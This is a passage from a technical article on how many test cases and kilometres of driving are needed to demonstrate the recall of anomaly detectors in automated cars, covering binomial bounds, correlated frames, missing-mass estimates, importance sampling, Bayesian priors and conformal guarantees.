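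Weighting also reduces the effective sample size of tests that are already small. The crate in the lane carries two thirds of the total weight, so whether the detector finds it largely decides the result, and the effective sample size is well below five. Ignoring harmless misses also discards useful information, because a detector that overlooks a dog behind a fence may well overlook one in the lane.

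A partial solution is to measure detection and danger separately. Whether a detector finds a crate depends mostly on its appearance and distance, while the danger depends on where it lies. A benchmark can therefore use all its objects, including the harmless ones, to estimate the recall $r_g$ for each group of similar objects at similar distances, and only then weight the groups by the danger $W_g$ they would pose in the lane:

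$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_g W_g\, r_g}{\sum_g W_g}$$

This assumes that detectors do equally well in both places. A crate on the hard shoulder is probably a fair substitute for one in the lane, but a crate in long grass behind a fence is not.

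## How many anomalies a test must contain

Splitting anomalies into groups by how dangerous they are leaves fewer objects in each group, and recall in a small group can be high by luck. A detector that catches 86% of crates in the long run has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 crates in a test.

### Tests with few or no misses

Let $r$ be the detector's true recall, and suppose the test contains $n$ independent anomalies. The detector catches all of them with probability $r^n$. To claim a recall of at least $r$ with 95% confidence, a developer needs a test that any worse detector would pass at most 5% of the time, so

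$$r^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}$$

This gives 59 anomalies for a recall of 95%, 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. For high recall, $n$ is about $3/(1-r)$, so demonstrating a miss rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many anomalies.

Allowing no misses is harsh on good detectors. One with a true recall of 99% passes the test with 59 anomalies only 55% of the time. If the developer allows $k$ misses, the exact binomial condition is

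$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}(1-r)^i\, r^{\,n-i} \le 0.05$$

| Misses allowed | Anomalies for 90% recall | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

With 208 anomalies and up to five misses allowed, the same detector passes about 98% of the time. The developer has to choose the row before the test. Adding anomalies after each miss until the detector passes gives a bad detector several chances to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

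Once a test is finished, solving the condition for $r$ gives a lower limit on recall. On the street videos of Maag and colleagues, the system tracked 23 of 26 objects (88%) for at least a fifth of their time in view. The lower limit is 73%, even if the objects were independent.

### The uncertainty of AUROC

AUROC is the average, over the anomalies, of the share of normal inputs that score lower. If normal inputs are plentiful, its standard error is therefore about $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of that share across anomalies. With $m$ normal inputs and an AUROC of $a$, the full formula is

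$$SE^2 = \frac{a(1-a) + (n-1)(Q_1 - a^2) + (m-1)(Q_2 - a^2)}{nm}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random anomalies both score higher than one random normal input, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random anomaly scores higher than two random normal inputs.

The earlier detectors A and B both had an AUROC of 90%. Detector A ranks nine in ten anomalies above all the normal data and the rest below all of it, so $s$ is 0.30. For detector B, whose scores for anomalies and normal data overlap gradually, $s$ is 0.15. With 50 anomalies, the standard errors are 4.2 and 2.1 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points could easily be due to chance. When two detectors are tested on the same anomalies, some of the chance variation affects both, so the standard error of their per-anomaly differences is a better guide.

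### Why frames are not independent

A detector that misses a grey crate in one video frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose $N$ objects appear in $m$ frames each, and the results for two frames of the same object have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average is then $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what independent frames would give, so the frames are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

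independent ones. With 50 objects, 60 frames each and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 48.2, and 3,000 frames are worth about 62. Filming each object for longer would hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $N/\rho$, or 62.5.

If the detector flags the object in 90% of these frames, the standard error is 3.8 points, not the 0.5 points that 3,000 independent frames would give. If it never misses, we could infer a recall of at least 99.9% from 3,000 independent frames, but only at least 94% from 50 independent objects. The simplest remedy is to count each object once and score it as found if the detector flags it early enough for the car to react.

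Anomalous objects in a test may not be independent, since many staged recordings come from the same few streets. If 50 objects lie in ten scenes with five objects each, and results within a scene have a correlation of 0.3, they estimate recall about as precisely as 23 independent objects would. Developers can allow for this without knowing the correlation by drawing whole scenes at random, with replacement, many times and measuring how much recall varies between draws.

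### From encounters to kilometres

Suppose a car meets one relevant anomaly every 10,000 km. Collecting 59 encounters takes about 590,000 km, and collecting 299 takes about 3 million km. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would cover the larger distance in a month. Showing the same recall for one kind of object that makes up 1% of encounters would take 300 million km, or eight and a half years with the same fleet.

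Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to whole cars, with miles in place of anomalies. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that automated cars must drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years. Showing with 95% confidence and 80% power that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't show, before release, that the cars are safe in terms of deaths and injuries.

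The recall test needs roughly 150 times less driving than the 275 million miles because anomalies are far more common than deaths, but it also shows much less about safety. A recall of 99% means one missed anomaly per million km. If one miss in 100 killed someone, missed anomalies alone would cause one death per 100 million km, compared with 0.68 from all causes for human drivers. Reducing this to a tenth of the human rate would require a miss rate below 0.07%. Demonstrating that takes about 4,400 encounters without a miss, or 44 million km of driving.

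### Kinds that nobody has recorded

If the test encounters are a random sample of what cars meet, and the developers haven't tuned the detector on them, the binomial bound already covers unknown kinds of object, because these appear in the sample as often as they do on the road. The bound doesn't cover them in staged tests, which include only objects that someone thought of.

Suppose developers record 200 anomalies in ordinary traffic, sort them into 45 kinds, and then stage each kind many times to measure recall. They also need to know how often the next anomaly will be of a kind missing from their list. The Good-Turing estimate is

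$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Taking any one anomaly out of the sample shows why this works. Its kind would be new to the remaining 199 only if it appeared once in the 200, so $f_1/n$ is the share of recorded anomalies that would have been surprises. If 18 kinds appeared once, the estimate is 9%. A staged recall of 99% then means an overall recall between about 90% and 99%, depending on how the detector does on the unlisted kinds.

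The estimate is uncertain too. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case mean squared error is about $0.61/n$, which makes the typical error at most 5.5 points or so for 200 anomalies. A guaranteed upper limit is much higher. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true chance $M$ satisfies

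$$M \le \frac{f_1}{n} + (1+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, the margin in the example is 36 points, so the limit is 45%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 10,200 anomalies, or 100 million km of driving. The formula is cautious because it has to hold for any distribution of kinds. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that the test contains every kind. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator of this chance is consistent for every distribution.

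The answer also depends on how finely anomalies are divided into kinds. Among the 200 anomalies, the number of kinds seen only once might be one if the kinds are as broad as "animal" and "furniture", but more than 100 if they are as narrow as "wet black dog at night". *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect with body-worn motion sensors. Splitting 14 activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 states, and the share of poorly covered states rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

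*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful definition. One of its suggestions is to count a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. A wet dog and a dry dog are then the same kind of anomaly if one change to the detector handles both.

Li and colleagues' bound also stays valid whenever testing ends, even if developers check the results repeatedly and stop when they like them. It works like a bet. In the simplest version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in each test is below 10%. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 if it finds no new kind of failure and by 0.1 if it does. If the chance is 10% or more, the gambler can't expect to gain and has at most a 5% probability of ever reaching $20, so reaching $20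 is evidence that the chance is lower. This takes 32 tests in a row without a new kind of failure, compared with 29 if the developer fixes the number of tests in advance. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times.

On recorded sessions of AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance was below 10%. Collecting the same number of road encounters would take 30 million km of driving, although a detector with fewer kinds of failure could pass sooner.

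### Choosing test cases more efficiently

A stratified test divides the anomalies into groups, measures recall $r_g$ in each and weights the results by how common each group is. Suppose 90% of encounters happen by day, where recall is 99%, and 10% at night, where it is 80%. A random sample of 300 encounters estimates the overall recall of 97.1% with a standard error of 0.97 points. Testing 207 by day and 93 at night reduces the error to 0.75 points and includes about three times as many night encounters. A random sample would need about 500 encounters to match that precision. Stratifying doesn't help, though, if every group has to pass separately. Showing 95% recall in each of five groups, with no misses, takes 295 anomalies in total.

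Importance sampling takes the idea further, usually in simulation, which also suits cases that Hodge and colleagues describe as too expensive or dangerous to record. The developer draws scenes from a distribution $q$ that contains more difficult cases than the real distribution $p$, and corrects for this with weights:

$$\widehat{\text{miss rate}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\text{miss}(x_i)$$

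Suppose a detector's only misses are half of the dark objects beyond 50 metres at night, and that dark objects like these make up 0.1% of encounters. Its overall miss rate is then 0.05%. Estimating that rate with a standard error one-tenth its size takes about 200,000 scenes drawn at their natural frequency, but only 300 if half the scenes contain such objects.

The saving depends on knowing the conditions in which the detector misses objects. If it also misses every object in a condition that nobody suspected, and that condition makes up another 0.05% of encounters, the 300 scenes will probably contain no example of it. The estimate would then be half the true value and still look precise. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists validated simulation models among the things that accelerated testing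 typically needs. The scenes also have to be realistic enough that the detector fails in the same conditions as it would in real operation.

### Silent recording in fleets

A monitor can run silently in customers' cars, without being able to act. If 10,000 cars each drive 15,000 km a year, they meet about 15,000 anomalies a year at the rate assumed above. Running silently also makes labelling easier. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor intervenes, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

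Finding the anomalies that the monitor misses is harder. If cars upload only flagged scenes, the developer can measure precision but not recall. The cars need a second trigger that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as hard braking by the driver. If braking reveals 50 encounters with anomalies and the monitor had flagged 40 of them, its recall is 80% for objects that drivers notice, but it may be lower for the rest.

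Labelling also adds cost, and Li and colleagues measured how far cheap automatic labels can reduce it. In one version of their method, an imperfect automatic labeller labelled every session, and reliable labels corrected its errors on a sample. This cut the number of reliable labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. The trade suits a fleet, where driving is cheap but expert review is expensive, and does not suit staged tests.

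### Prior beliefs

The calculations so far ignore everything the developer knew before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use Bayesian inference to include it. The assessor states only a prior confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some ambitious goal $\varepsilon$. Among all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the least favourable one. After $n$ trials without a failure, and ignoring an adjustment for the best achievable failure rate, the confidence that the rate is below a required limit $p$ is at least

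$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require fall to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and rise to 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

The same formula works for recall. Suppose the goal is a miss rate of 0.1% and the requirement is 1%. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the detector meets the goal needs 83 encounters without a miss instead of 299. At 50% confidence the number is 326, and at 10% it is 569. The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest evidence such as formal verification of simple backup systems, but a learned anomaly detector does not offer such evidence. High AUROC values on public datasets can't justify it either unless they predict detection on the road, which is in doubt. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous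 Vehicle Safety*, someone who co-wrote a Bayesian answer to Kalra and Paddock concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

Software updates weaken the evidence further. If the first version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse, Zhao and colleagues require 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence they require 170 million, more than the first version needed, because the assessor no longer has a direct prior belief that the new version meets the goal. Anomaly detectors are easier to retest because developers can run each new version on stored recordings, as long as they haven't used those recordings to improve it.

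In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor wants to show that a monitor fails on at most 1% of its decisions, but allows some doubt about whether successive decisions are independent. As the record without failures grows, the worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero, because a very long record without failures can also mean that conditions stayed easy.

### What conformal methods guarantee

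Conformal methods compare each new input with a calibration set, as the p-values of Magesh and colleagues do. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state the basic guarantee. If a new normal input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely, then

$$P(\hat{p} \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

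This limits the false alarm rate to $\alpha$. Recent papers, including *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026), rely on the same condition. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the guarantee hardly depends on the scoring model. It holds even for a detector that gives images random scores. At an $\alpha$ of 5%, such a detector would flag 5% of normal inputs but only 5% of anomalies.

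The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has just one. With 199 calibration images and a 5% target, the actual false alarm rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With 9,999 images, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 points. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that holds for the developer's own set with a chosen probability.

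Successive frames are not exchangeable with a random selection of calibration frames, so whole drives are a better unit than single frames. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor on complete successful runs to limit the share of new successful runs with any false alarm. This limit doesn't extend to tasks unlike those in the calibration runs, and the method doesn't limit missed failures.

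Some variants tolerate a change of conditions. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares robust conformal prediction, which assumes that the shift stays within a fixed statistical distance, with an adaptive method that allows any shift but gives a slightly weaker guarantee. Adaptive methods are adjusted after each observed outcome. This suits predictions of where another car will be in two seconds, since its position can then be checked, but when a car's perception system misses an object, the error may never be discovered.

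A conformal guarantee on misses is possible with labelled anomalies. For a calibration miss rate of $\hat{R}$ on $n$ examples, the rule used in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If the threshold is low enough to catch every anomaly in the calibration set, 99 anomalies are enough to guarantee an expected miss rate of at most 1%. This is fewer than 299 because the guarantee is again only for the average across calibration sets. The true miss rate could be above 1% for 37% of calibration sets of that size.

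The new anomalies must also be exchangeable with the old ones, and this condition can fail even for familiar objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* calibrated a threshold on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects, but the threshold missed 28% to 36% at night. Calibrating on night images brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The threshold cannot be recalibrated this way for a kind of object that nobody has recorded.
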